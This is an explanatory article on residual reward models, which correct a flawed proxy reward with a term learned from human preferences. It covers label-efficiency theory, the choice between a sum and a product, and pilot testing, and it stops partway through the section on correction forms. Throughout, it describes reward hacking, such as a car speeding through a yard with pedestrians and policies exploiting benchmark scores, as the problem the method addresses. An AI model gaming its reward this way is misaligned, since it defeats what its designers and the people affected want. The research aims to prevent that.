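# Residual reward models: learning a correction on top of a proxy reward

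## What it means to correct a proxy reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to earn a high numerical score. Somebody has to supply the score, and one written quickly or with little effort is usually wrong in some cases. A residual reward model keeps such a score and adds a correction, which an algorithm fits to a small number of human judgements. Researchers hope the correction is easier to learn than a whole new score.

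### Rewards, returns and policies

A small driverless car has to cross 100 metres of a factory yard, with obstacles on the way, to reach a goal. Its *state* is the information that matters for what happens next, which here is its position, its speed and the locations of the obstacles. Its *action* is the steering and acceleration it applies. A *policy* is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The *reward* is a number for each step, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over a drive. Many algorithms discount later rewards, so they count slightly less. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

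Suppose the engineer's reward gives 10 points for reaching the goal, −10 for hitting an obstacle, and −0.1 for every second on the way. It has no term for speed itself. A car that crosses at 5 metres per second takes 20 seconds and earns 8 points, while one that crosses at 20 metres per second takes 5 seconds and earns 9.5. Training therefore pushes the car to cross faster, as long as it hits nothing, even though people walk in the yard.

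The engineer's formula is a *proxy reward*, an easily obtained reward that exists before anyone collects judgements. A person or a language model may write it, or an algorithm may infer it from demonstrations. Some papers call it the prior reward. The *true reward* expresses what people want, including their preferences about speed, but we can observe it only through a few judgements or measurements. A car that races through the yard is *reward hacking* because it scores well on the proxy reward but badly on the true reward.

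### Why rewards are hard to write

The yard reward has an obvious hole. Rewards in published research on self-driving cars have had worse ones, as Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, found when they reviewed 19 publications. For nine of the rewards they could estimate the return of two trips: one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway, and one in which it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return. The team then worked out how rarely a car would have to crash before each reward ranked driving above staying parked. Even the strictest reward would approve a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where the comparison is unfair.)

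Driving rewards are hard to design partly because a drive affects so many things. Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. Each needs a measurement and a weight, and the right weights differ between regions and stakeholders. A reward that omits an attribute gives no direct incentive to improve it. Most of the value of a drive also comes at the end, which tempts designers to add hints about how to drive. Thirteen of the 19 publications did this, but the hints can discourage good driving. For example, a penalty for changing lanes also discourages moving away from an erratic driver.

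Even experts often write rewards that don't match the task. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey in which 92% of 24 practitioners had arrived at their latest reward by trial and error. It also describes an experiment in which 30 experts wrote rewards for a toy problem on a small grid. The agent should spend as much time as possible fed but can eat only when it is not thirsty. Of these experts, 53% wrote rewards whose best policy departed significantly from the task. A typical mistake was to score each situation by how good it looked, without accounting for the algorithm adding up the scores over 200 steps. The yard reward can mislead in the same way, because a tenth of a point per second looks negligible but alone determines the choice between the slow crossing and the fast one.

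Language models now often write better reward code than people do, but this has not solved the problem. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared several methods in which a language model writes a reward, trains a policy on it and revises the reward. On the walking and crawling tasks of HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid problems, nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own score. Two of the researchers watched the results, and all nine looked unnatural to them. Two raters make for a small study, but simple scripted policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned comparable scores, which supports their judgment. The benchmark's own reward was therefore at fault, and better reward code cannot fix that while the flawed score still decides which code to keep.

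### Learning from preferences

People who cannot write down a good reward can often still recognise good behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced a training method based on this. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. Each answer is a *preference label*. A short clip is a *segment*, and a whole episode, such as the entire drive in the yard, is a *trajectory*. The contractors took three to five seconds on an average pair, and an experiment used between half an hour and five hours of human time. The number of labels a project can collect is its *label budget*.

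Turning comparisons into a reward requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the chance of preferring behaviour A to behaviour B depends only on the difference in their total reward R:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

A lead of 2 points gives an 88% chance of being preferred, and equal totals give 50%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points predicts who wins. Fitting means adjusting the reward until its predicted probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. A reward model fitted using only labels is a *from-scratch reward model*.

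Suppose the true reward in the yard is the engineer's formula minus 0.7 points for each second spent above 10 metres per second. The slow drive still earns 8, but the fast drive drops from 9.5 to 6, so a labeller who follows the Bradley–Terry model picks the slow drive 88% of the time. Under the proxy alone, the same model predicts that the labeller would pick the fast drive 82% of the time. A correction has to learn from labels that contradict the proxy in this way.

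Clips and whole drives carry different information. If we cut a two-second clip from the middle of each drive, the proxy deducts 0.2 points from both and so predicts an even split in preferences, while the true reward predicts that 80% of answers favour the slow clip. A real labeller might also credit the fast car with getting further, which the sum of rewards inside the clip does not count. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) collect preferences over whole trajectories, which take longer to watch, to reduce mismatches between the assumed model of choice and the way people really choose.

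Comparing clips of equal length also doesn't determine the overall level of the reward, because adding one point to every second raises both clips' totals equally and changes no prediction. Christiano and colleagues normalize their learned reward to an average of zero for this reason. In the yard, the level matters because drives differ in length, so an extra point per second would reward the car for taking longer.

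### The decomposition, and why it is empty on its own

Written out for a step from state s to state s′ under action a, the idea is

$$r_{\text{true}}(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

where g is the *correction*, or residual. In the yard, g is −0.7 per second above 10 metres per second and zero otherwise. Training uses the *corrected reward*, the proxy combined with whatever estimate of g the labels have produced.

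The true reward equals the proxy plus a correction g for every proxy, because g is defined as the true reward minus the proxy. The equation holds even if the proxy is a table of random numbers, or if it is the true reward with its sign reversed, in which case g is twice the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore state it "without loss of generality". But because the equation holds for every proxy, it gives no reason to expect that learning g will take fewer labels than learning the true reward directly. If the proxy is useless, g has to supply the entire true reward and also cancel the proxy.

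Any saving depends on a further assumption, that g is simpler than the true reward in some particular way. For example, g may be *small*. The designer can then apply *shrinkage*, a penalty or bound that keeps the correction near zero unless the labels support a larger one. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) uses a bound. The yard correction of 0.7 is small compared with the 10 points for the goal, but it is seven times the time penalty, and over the fast drive it adds up to 3.5 points, enough to reverse a lead of 1.5.

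A *sparse* correction is zero almost everywhere. The correction in the yard example is sparse if the car seldom exceeds 10 metres per second, but not once training on the proxy has made the car drive fast. A *smooth* correction takes similar values in similar states, so a label on a drive at 15 metres per second also helps estimate the correction at 16. The yard correction is smooth except at the threshold, where it jumps.

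The last common assumption is that g is *mostly negative*, meaning that the proxy rewards bad behaviour too much and rarely rewards good behaviour too little. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that most known examples of reward hacking involve rewards that are too high, and the speeding car is one of these. The lane-change penalty is a counterexample. It punishes a manoeuvre that is sometimes right, so the correction there has to be positive, and a method that favours negative corrections would start with a bias in the wrong direction.

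A good correction also doesn't have to reproduce g exactly, as long as its errors don't change the behaviour that training produces. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call a reward misspecified only if the best policy under it earns less true return than the best policy possible. A proxy equal to twice the true reward would be far off in most states but do no harm, because it ranks every policy correctly.

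### Where the idea came from

Adding a learned human term to a coded reward dates back at least to *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010). Knox and Stone's earlier system, TAMER, learned a model of a trainer's approval and disapproval. In the 2010 paper, they tested eight ways of combining that model with ordinary reinforcement learning, on a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. One was to train on the coded reward plus a weight times the predicted human approval.

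The formula is the same as for a corrected proxy, but the roles are reversed. Knox and Stone treated the coded reward as flawless by definition and the human signal as informative but fallible, so they cut the human signal's weight by 2% after every episode, which leaves about 13% of it after a hundred. A follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012), compared the four most promising ways to combine the two signals on a second task, balancing a pole. Adding the human term to the reward was the weakest of the four, and letting it influence the choice of action directly worked better. This result is poor evidence against correcting a proxy, because a coded reward that is already right needs no correction, and human feedback can only speed up the search.

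The residual structure came to reward learning from image recognition. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) addressed the problem that deeper neural networks were doing worse than shallower ones, even on their own training data. They had each block of layers learn only the difference between its input x and the desired output H(x), then added x back. A plain 34-layer network misclassified 28.5% of test images, against 27.9% for an 18-layer one. The change reduced the deeper network's error to 25.0% without adding parameters. It can make learning easier even though both arrangements can, in principle, represent the same functions. He and colleagues expected this to happen when the target function is closer to returning the input unchanged than to returning zero, which corresponds to the small-correction assumption in reward learning.

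Robotics researchers have applied the same idea to controllers. In *Residual Policy Learning*, Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018) trained a network to adjust an existing controller's actions. The adjustment starts at zero so that a perfect controller would begin unchanged. In one test, a controller designed for a high-friction block pushed a slippery block off the table. After a million simulated steps, the adjusted controller could push the block to the target, while a robot trained from scratch for as long never touched it. *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (2018) independently introduced the same method, and more recent work such as *Residual MPC* (2025) applies it to robot locomotion.

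A residual reward adds a learned correction to the engineer's reward, and the policy is then trained as usual on the corrected reward. A residual policy instead adjusts the yard car's steering and throttle and leaves the engineer's reward unchanged. Training a residual policy on the yard reward would make a cautious car drive faster, because that reward still favors speed.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence about what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. It infers the likely true objectives from that reward and plans cautiously under the uncertainty. In 2025, two concurrent papers learned the correction itself from preferences. Cao and colleagues did this for simulated and real robots, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did it for proxies that lead to badly wrong behaviour. In *CoRe* (Ni, Lu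 and Cai, 2026), a language model keeps rewriting the coded part of the reward during training, and a vision-language model, which can judge video, supplies the preferences instead of people.

### The decisions in order

An engineer who wants to repair the yard reward has to decide, roughly in this order:

1. Whether to correct the proxy at all. If most of it is wrong, learning a reward from scratch may need no more labels.
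2. What form the correction takes. It could be a term to add or a factor to multiply by, and it needs speed among its inputs, since the written reward never used it.
3. What to fit it to, preference labels or a few measurements of the true reward, and how much shrinkage to apply.
4. Which drives to show the labellers. If nobody ever compares a fast crossing with a slow one, the labels will contain very little about speed.
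5. What the correction should do in *unlabelled states*, those unlike anything in the labelled drives, such as a yard covered in ice.
6. How to check the corrected reward, first before training on it and then again on the car that training produces.

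## Deciding whether to correct the proxy or learn the reward from scratch

The engineer in the factory yard has a flawed formula and a limited number of labels, which could be used to learn either a correction to the formula or a reward model from scratch. Learning a correction can save labels for two separate reasons. If the proxy is roughly right, it gives the learner a *head start*, which saves a fixed number of labels however accurate the reward has to be. If the proxy is also wrong in a simple way, for example in only a few features, the correction improves at a *better rate* with added labels than a reward learned from scratch would, and the saving grows with the accuracy the engineer wants.

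### A head start

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of 100 features of a drive, such as its duration, energy use and distance from people. Suppose also that each label measures one weight, with a noise variance of 1. Real preference labels are less direct, since each compares two drives that differ in many features, but this simpler case has an exact solution.

For each weight the learner has a starting value p and n measurements with average y. It estimates the weight as

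$$\hat{w} = \frac{n\,y + k\,p}{n + k}$$

where k is the strength of the shrinkage. The starting value counts for as much as k labels. Let t be the mean squared distance between the true weights and their starting values. The best choice is k = 1/t, which gives an expected squared error per weight of E = 1/(n + 1/t). The number of labels per weight needed for a target error E is therefore

$$n = \frac{1}{E} - \frac{1}{t}$$

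A from-scratch model starts every weight at zero. If the true weights are typically about 1 in size, t = 1 and the starting point is worth one label per weight. A proxy whose weights are typically off by 0.2 has t = 0.04 and is worth 25 labels per weight.

| Target error per weight | Labels per weight from zero | Labels per weight from the proxy | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 24 | 0 | 24 (100%) |
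| 0.02 | 49 | 25 | 24 (49%) |
| 0.001 | 999 | 975 | 24 (2%) |

The proxy always saves 24 labels per weight, or 2,400 over all 100 weights. That is the whole label budget if the proxy is already accurate enough, about half of it if the reward must be moderately accurate, and almost none of it if the reward must be very accurate.

A bad proxy may do little damage if the shrinkage is set correctly. If the proxy's weights have the right sizes but the wrong signs, then t = 4. With the best shrinkage for that distance, reaching an error of 0.02 takes about 50 labels per weight, one more than starting from zero. But an engineer who still believes that the weights are off by only 0.2 will set k to 25 and need 353 labels per weight. Nearly all of the extra labels are needed because the engineer trusts the proxy too much, and finding out how much to trust it also takes some labels.

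Statisticians call this method biased regularization, because it pulls the weights toward a known model instead of toward zero. Kuzborskij and Orabona (2014), in *Fast Rates by Transferring from Auxiliary Hypotheses*, point out that it amounts to a Gaussian prior centred on the known model. They analyse a broader family of methods, in which the learner adds a linear correction to the output of any existing predictor. They bound the gap between a model's error on its m training labels and its error on new data. One part of the bound shrinks as 1/√m and another as 1/m. Cutting the gap to a tenth takes a hundred times as many labels at the 1/√m rate, but ten times as many at the 1/m rate.

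The slow part of the bound is multiplied by a factor that grows with the old model's error on the new task. If that error is close to zero, the fast part dominates. If the old model fits the new task poorly, the learner gets the usual slow rate. In between, the slow part shrinks but doesn't vanish, and it dominates once there are enough labels, so here too an imperfect proxy helps mostly when labels are few. The result also gives engineers a reason to measure the uncorrected proxy's error on the true task before training a correction.

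Language-model training shows a similar pattern. In *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) considered a developer who has several existing reward models and doesn't know which of them, if any, match human preferences. Their algorithm estimates how good a policy each one produces and uses the most promising one to collect new labels. If at least one reward model is good, the algorithm's early policies fall only slightly short of the best possible policy. Over T rounds, the total shortfall eventually grows only as √T, but that guarantee comes from a policy the algorithm learns from the labels it has collected, so the imperfect reward models help only in the early stage.

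### A better rate when the proxy is wrong in few features

The calculation above treated all 100 weights as slightly wrong. In the yard formula, by contrast, the engineer got the goal, the obstacles and the time right but left out speed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect this kind of error to be common. They argue that a proxy can produce very bad behaviour even when correcting its reward for a few kinds of step would fix it, and that fewer labels are needed when the correction has fewer dimensions than the full reward.

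Bastani (2018), in *Predicting with Proxies*, worked out how much further they go, for prediction problems in business and medicine. In her setting there are plenty of data on a proxy outcome, such as which hotels people click on, and few on the true outcome, such as which hotels they book. Both outcomes are linear in the same d features, and the two sets of weights differ in only s places. Her estimator has two steps:

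1. Fit the proxy's weights to the plentiful data by ordinary least squares.
2. Fit the true weights to the scarce data, with a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute differences from the proxy's weights.

The absolute-value penalty, known as the lasso, sets most of the differences to exactly zero. Noise then enters the estimate through only a few weights, plus a logarithmic cost for finding out which ones they are. If σ² is the noise variance and ξ the target for the sum of the absolute errors in the weights, the number of true labels grows as

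$$\frac{d^2\sigma^2}{\xi^2} \;\text{ without the proxy, and as }\; \frac{s^2\sigma^2\log^2(d\sigma/\xi)}{\xi^2} \;\text{ with it.}$$

If five of 100 feature weights are wrong, s log d is about 23, counting only d inside the logarithm. This reduces the labels needed by a factor of about 19, ignoring constants that the theory doesn't specify. Unlike the head start of 24 labels, this factor shrinks only slowly as the target becomes stricter. However, it depends on sparsity, and by the same rough count the advantage disappears once 22 of the 100 weights are wrong.

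The guarantee requires that the true weights be bounded and that the features with wrong weights not be too strongly correlated with the others in the scarce data. It also requires enough proxy data, because noise in the proxy's weights makes every difference between them and the true weights look slightly non-zero. The amount needed grows with s²d². A hand-written formula meets this last condition automatically, since the engineer knows its weights exactly, but a proxy learned from demonstrations may not. Bastani extends the result to logistic regression, which the Bradley–Terry model reduces to when the reward is linear in known features.

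Simpler ways of using the proxy don't achieve this saving. One is to average the proxy's weights with weights fitted to the true labels, and another is to fit one model to both datasets, counting the true labels more heavily. Bastani proved that each improves on the better of the proxy and the model fitted only to true labels by at most a constant factor. The squared penalty behind the head-start calculation doesn't exploit sparsity either, because it pulls every weight toward the proxy by the same proportion.

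Bastani ran a simulation with 100 features, 1,000 proxy observations and 150 true ones. When about ten of the proxy's weights were wrong, the two-step estimator predicted almost as well as an oracle given the proxy's errors in advance. When all 100 were wrong, it predicted only slightly better than the weighted fit and much worse than the oracle.

Her real datasets suggest that sparse errors do occur, because some causes of error affect only a few features, as forgetting about speed did in the yard. On 2.2 million hotel listings shown to Expedia users, a model of clicks and a model of bookings had nearly the same weights except for price, because people browse expensive hotels that they don't book. With samples of 10,000 listings, the two-step estimator closed half the gap between the best simpler method and a model trained on all the data, and it identified price as a source of error in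 roughly 70% of trials. In a second study she adapted a diabetes predictor from 980 patients of two larger healthcare providers to 301 patients of a smaller one, and the two-step estimator again predicted best. It often changed the weight on a diagnosis code for obesity, which the larger providers had recorded for 5.6% of patients and the smaller one for 0.9%. Body-mass indices did not differ significantly, so the gap came from how often staff recorded the code. It also often changed the weight on a diagnosis that requires patients to fast, which physicians at the smaller provider seemed less willing to ask of them.

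A sparse correction has no advantage if the true reward is just as sparse. In *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) studied how to learn a reward that depends on only k of d features from preference labels, without a proxy. They proved that the smallest achievable error with n labels is proportional to (k/n) log(d/k), and that a lasso-type penalty comes close to it. So if the labellers in the yard care about three features out of 100, a from-scratch model with the right penalty can already learn from few labels, and a correction has to involve fewer than three features to beat it. In Bastani's examples, only the difference between the individual models was sparse.

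A difference in units can also make the correction look dense. If the engineer's points are twice as large as the labellers' preferences imply, every weight in the formula is wrong, although one scale factor would fix them all. To avoid this, Bastani rescaled clicks, which were about ten times as frequent as bookings.

### Smooth and jagged corrections

Many rewards are not weighted sums of known features, so a neural network may have to learn a curve. The number of labels it needs then depends on how irregular the curve is. *Hypothesis Transfer Learning via Transformation Functions* (Du, Singh and colleagues, 2016) analyses several ways of combining an old model with a new one in this case, including adding an offset, which is the same as a correction. In the paper's example, the old function oscillates faster and faster toward one end, and the new function is the old one plus x. Learning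 the new function directly takes many data points, whereas learning the offset only requires fitting a straight line.

They measure smoothness with an exponent α between 0 and 1, where a higher value means that the function changes less abruptly. With n labels and d input dimensions, and with ample data on the old function, the error of a standard smoothing method falls as

$$n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha + d)}$$

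where α belongs to the offset. Without the old model the same formula holds with the α of the target function. In one dimension, cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many labels when α is 0.5, and about 32 times as many when α is close to 1. A smooth correction to a jagged proxy therefore improves at a better rate, as a sparse one does.

The same formula favors learning from scratch when the proxy is less smooth than the true reward. For example, the yard's true reward might fall steadily with speed, while the proxy is a vision-language model's score for camera frames, which jumps with shadows and viewing angles. A from-scratch model only has to learn one slope, but a correction has to learn the slope and also cancel every jump, so its α is as low as the proxy's. Similarly, in the linear case, if the true reward uses three features and the proxy puts weight on 60 others, the correction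 has 63 non-zero weights. More generally, Bastani points out that estimating a proxy's error from scarce data can be harder than estimating the true model directly, which is why she had to assume sparsity to prove her results.

Du and colleagues first tested transfer between two robotics datasets, using 320 points from the old task. With 40 labelled points from the new task, their best transfer method had a mean squared error of 0.052, against 0.063 for the best model trained on the new data alone. With 320 new points, transfer no longer helped, and the errors were 0.041 and 0.040. With only ten new points, one of the four transfer variants did much worse than the best model without transfer, with an error of 0.146 against 0.080.

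The second experiment was to predict a person's reaction times from brain scans, using 80 trials from that person and 300 from other people. Models trained only on the other people did worse than guessing the average. Learning an offset to those models gave predictions about as accurate on average as training on the one person, and the accuracy varied much less: the standard deviation of R², the share of variance explained, fell from 0.24 to 0.07. So a proxy that is useless by itself can still be worth correcting. However, the method could also choose how heavily to weight the model trained on other people, a safeguard that a plain sum with a fixed proxy lacks.

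For language models, *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, De Souza and colleagues, 2025) gives sufficient conditions for plentiful proxy preferences to reduce the number of expert labels needed. The conditions relate the policy learned from the proxy preferences to the ideal policy. Whenever the proxy policy responds similarly to two prompts, the ideal policy must too. Every pattern of response in the ideal policy must also appear somewhere in the proxy policy, and a few numbers must be enough to describe these patterns. In the yard example, the first condition fails if the proxy leads the car to treat a yard with people in it the same as an empty one. The correction then has to learn from the expert labels a distinction that the true reward depends on.

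### Which errors need correcting

The head-start calculation, Bastani's bounds and those of Du and colleagues all measure how closely a learned model matches the true one. But the engineer wants a good policy, and many errors in a reward never affect it. The proxy scores the fast crossing at 20 metres per second 1.5 points higher than the slow one at 5, and the correction only has to reverse that lead. Over a five-second drive, any penalty of more than 0.3 points for each second above the threshold is enough, although the true penalty is 0.7. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) gives the general rule, credited to earlier work by Pukdee and colleagues, that an estimation error flips a ranking only if it exceeds the margin between the two outcomes, so fewer comparisons are needed when margins are wide. The number also depends on how well the comparisons connect the outcomes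 with one another.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, go further and ask what each error does during training. They study *policy gradient* methods, the usual way to train language models with rewards. The policy gives each possible output y a score, and a higher score means a higher probability π(y). In the simplest version of their model, training changes the score at the rate

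$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - V\bigr)$$

where r(y) is the output's reward and V is the policy's current average reward. An output gains only if its reward is above average, and it gains in proportion to how often the policy already produces it.

Two kinds of proxy error are usually harmless. If the proxy misjudges a bad output but still scores it below the policy's initial average, training still makes that output less likely. And if the policy almost never produces an output, a wrong reward for it has almost no effect on training. The harmful errors overrate bad outputs. If a bad output has the highest proxy reward, training can end in reward hacking. If the proxy only scores it above average, but the policy produces it more often than the best output, training can stall on that output for a long time.

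Underrating an output can even help. In one of their simulations, the best output earns 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. If the policy starts with probability 0.001 on the best output and 0.1 on the mediocre one, the average reward is about −0.82, and the formula makes the mediocre output's score grow 89 times as fast as the best one's. The policy soon produces the mediocre output almost always, and then learns very slowly. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, the policy moves directly toward the best one. Shang and colleagues proved that lowering the starting probability of the best output can make the delay caused by the accurate reward arbitrarily long.

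The effect also appeared in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, when it was trained to follow two instructions at once. One instruction might be to start the response with a verb. In one version, each satisfied instruction earned half a point, and in the other, the model had to satisfy both to earn anything. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, it could end up learning only that one with half points, but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. With some other pairs of instructions, the half points worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed. Partial credit is also useful early in training if the model almost never satisfies both instructions.

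Someone with a limited label budget should first look for behaviour that the proxy overrates and the policy is likely to produce. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues equate these harmful errors with the overly high rewards that their method mainly targets. The results also mean that a correction that matches the true reward more closely may slow training if it restores reward for mediocre behaviour.

However, the theory should not reassure the engineer much about rare behaviour. It covers a single prompt and a simple policy with exact gradients, and its guarantee for improbable outputs weakens exponentially as training gets longer. At first, the car may never cross the yard at 20 metres per second, but each slightly faster crossing earns slightly more reward, so training can gradually increase its speed until it reaches drives that were improbable at the start. Shang and colleagues' full equation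 allows for this spread, because raising the score of one output also raises the scores of outputs with similar features.

### A pilot test

None of the assumptions that favour a correction can be checked from the proxy alone, but a small set of labels gives a first answer. A hundred pairs may be enough. Labelling them would take less than ten minutes at the pace Christiano and colleagues reported for short clips, though whole drives take longer. The pairs should include drives from a policy trained on the proxy, because those contain the behaviour that the proxy scores too highly. Shang and colleagues found that accuracy on examples from the policy's own training set predicted the results of training much better than accuracy on RewardBench2, a general benchmark.

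The engineer first counts how often the proxy ranks a pair differently from the labeller. If they disagree on 20 of the 100 pairs, the true disagreement rate plausibly lies between 13% and 29%. Some of this disagreement comes from noise in the labels, since even the true reward would disagree with 12% of Bradley–Terry labels on pairs that are 2 points apart. The engineer can estimate this noise by showing some pairs to a second labeller. If the noise rate were 12% on every pair, the two labellers would disagree on about 21% of pairs. A proxy that disagrees with the labellers no more often than noise alone would cause may need no correction, at least for behaviour like that in the pilot.

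The engineer can next check whether the errors cluster. If 30% of pairs include a drive above 10 metres per second, about six of the 20 disagreements should include one by chance. If 17 do, speed is a likely cause, and the correction is probably sparse. Errors spread evenly over every kind of drive suggest either noisy labels or a proxy that is wrong throughout. With 100 candidate features, a few clusters will appear by chance, so the engineer should test any suspected feature on pairs that weren't used to find it.

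The most direct evidence comes from fitting at least three candidates and comparing them on held-out labels: the proxy alone (perhaps with a fitted scale factor), the corrected proxy, and a from-scratch model with its own suitable penalty. Du and colleagues provide some theoretical support for this comparison. They proved that choosing among candidates on a separate validation set gives an error of the same order as the best candidate's, and that the set has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Including the from-scratch model keeps a misleading proxy from doing lasting harm.

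Holding out 30 of the 100 pairs would leave too few for a fair comparison, because an accuracy of 80% on 30 pairs has a standard error of 7 points. With five-fold cross-validation, the engineer fits each model five times, leaving out a different fifth of the pairs each time, so every pair is tested once. Suppose the corrected reward gets 14 pairs right that the proxy gets wrong, and gets four wrong that the proxy gets right, raising accuracy from 80% to 90%. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time.

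A better ranking does not guarantee a better policy. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 different reward models each and checked whether the reward models' ranking accuracy predicted how much the language models improved. They also tried a version of the accuracy measure that ignores errors on outputs scored below the policy's average. This version usually predicted improvement better, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The pilot is therefore more useful for ruling out a bad correction than for confirming a good one.

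Repeating the comparison with half the labels shows whether the proxy's advantage shrinks as the number of labels grows. If the from-scratch model is far behind at 50 labels but has nearly caught up at 100, the proxy helps only when labels are scarce, and a project that can collect thousands of labels may do just as well without it. If the corrected reward keeps or extends its lead, the correction is probably simpler than the full reward, and further labels are better used to train the correction.

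## Choosing the form of the correction: a sum, a product or new features

The corrections so far have all been terms added to the proxy. An engineer can also multiply the proxy by a learned factor, rescale it, or give it a feature it lacks. With enough flexibility, most of these forms can reproduce almost any true reward. They differ mainly in which of the proxy's errors they can fix with a simple correction, and simpler corrections need fewer labels.

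### Sums and products

Write p for the proxy. An additive correction g and a multiplicative correction m give the corrected rewards

$$r = p + g \qquad\text{and}\qquad r = m\,p$$

Each form can imitate the other, because

$$m\,p = p + (m-1)\,p \qquad\text{and}\qquad p + g = \left(1 + \frac{g}{p}\right)p$$

A sum can imitate a product, and vice versa, but the imitation is usually more complicated than the original. Multiplying the proxy p by 0.1 is the same as adding −0.9p, a term that changes with the proxy. Replacing a constant penalty with a product requires a factor that depends on the proxy and grows without limit as the proxy approaches zero. A sum is therefore simpler when something matters equally regardless of how well the rest of the task goes, such as the yard's penalty of 0.7 points per second of speeding. A product is simpler when a condition changes how much everything else is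 worth. For example, OpenAI has multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score when training its language models.

When the correction is a sum, a high proxy score can outweigh the penalty for violating a condition such as a safety rule. Suppose a robot can score 10 on its task by breaking the rule or 6 by keeping it. Subtracting 3 points for a violation still leaves 7, so breaking the rule scores higher. Multiplying the score by 0.1 instead, which is a form of *gating*, reduces it to 1, so the robot scores higher by keeping the rule.

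| Behaviour | Task score | With a penalty of 3 | With a gate of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the rule | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Breaks the rule, does the task very well | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Breaks the rule, does the task badly | 2 | −1 | 0.2 |

Breaking the rule increases the reward under the penalty whenever it adds more than 3 points to the task score, but under the gate only if it multiplies the score by more than ten. But the gate is too lenient in the last row, where it ranks a clumsy violation above doing nothing. Some trade-offs are also legitimate. For example, people may well accept a little more energy use for a faster delivery, and a sum with the right exchange rate captures that preference.

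Limiting the size of an additive correction makes it easier for a high proxy reward to outweigh it. Cao and colleagues keep their correction between −1 and 1 at each step, so it cannot reverse a difference of more than 2 points in proxy reward in a single step, however many labels contradict the proxy. They rescale proxies that vary too widely for this range.

Language models that write rewards can also choose the wrong form. Cao and colleagues asked GPT-5 for a reward for a simulated two-legged walker. It chose the right quantities (speed, uprightness and height) but added them, whereas the benchmark's true reward multiplies a posture score by a speed score. A walker that stands still gets half of the maximum reward under GPT-5's formula and a sixth under the true one. A walker that slides along the ground at the target speed while lying flat would get about 62% under GPT-5's formula and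 13% under the true one. An additive correction to GPT-5's reward has to learn how posture and speed interact, even though the proxy already measures both.

A weakness of products is that they depend on where the proxy's zero lies. If the proxy is zero in some state, no factor can raise it. In Cao and colleagues' four-legged robot task, the true reward is uprightness, from 0 to 1, times a speed score. Their proxy measures only posture and runs from −1 when the robot is upside down to 0 when it is perfectly upright. A product would therefore give a perfectly upright robot zero reward whether it walks or not. Adding 1 to the proxy makes it equal to the uprightness factor, so m needs to depend only on speed. Cao and colleagues used a sum, which doesn't have this problem.

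If the proxy return is negative, a factor between 0 and 1 that is meant as a penalty raises it instead. A car that hits an obstacle after five seconds in the yard has a proxy return of −10.5. A factor of 0.1 for speeding raises the return to −1.05, so crashing at speed scores higher than crashing slowly. Applying the factor at every step is no safer, because each second normally subtracts 0.1 points but would subtract only 0.01 while the car is speeding. The car could speed across the yard, brake just before the goal and collect the full 10 points.

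Adding a constant to make every return positive removes the reversal but also changes the trade-offs. With a factor of 0.9 for speeding, the fast drive scores 8.55 and beats the slow drive's 8. If we first add 20 points to every drive, the slow drive wins by 28 to 26.55. Preferences between clips of equal length don't determine the reward's zero point, so someone has to choose it before multiplying a proxy learned from them. In unlabelled states, shrinkage should pull the correction toward "no change", which is g = 0 for a sum and m = 1 for a product.

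### Rescaling the proxy and using its value as an input

A third form combines a scale factor with an offset:

$$r = a\,p + b(s,a')$$

Here a is a single number, and the offset b depends on the state s and the action a′. The statisticians Kennedy and O'Hagan used this form to correct simulations of physical systems. It can fix a proxy in the wrong units by changing one number, whereas a plain sum needs a correction proportional to p everywhere. A fitted scale near zero means that the model has discarded the proxy, and a negative one means that the proxy points the wrong way. But a single scale can't represent a proxy that is reliable in an open yard and unreliable near people. Either the offset has to correct for that difference, or the scale has to vary with the state.

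Cao and colleagues use a more flexible form, in which the correction takes the proxy's value as an input:

$$r = p + g(s,a',p)$$

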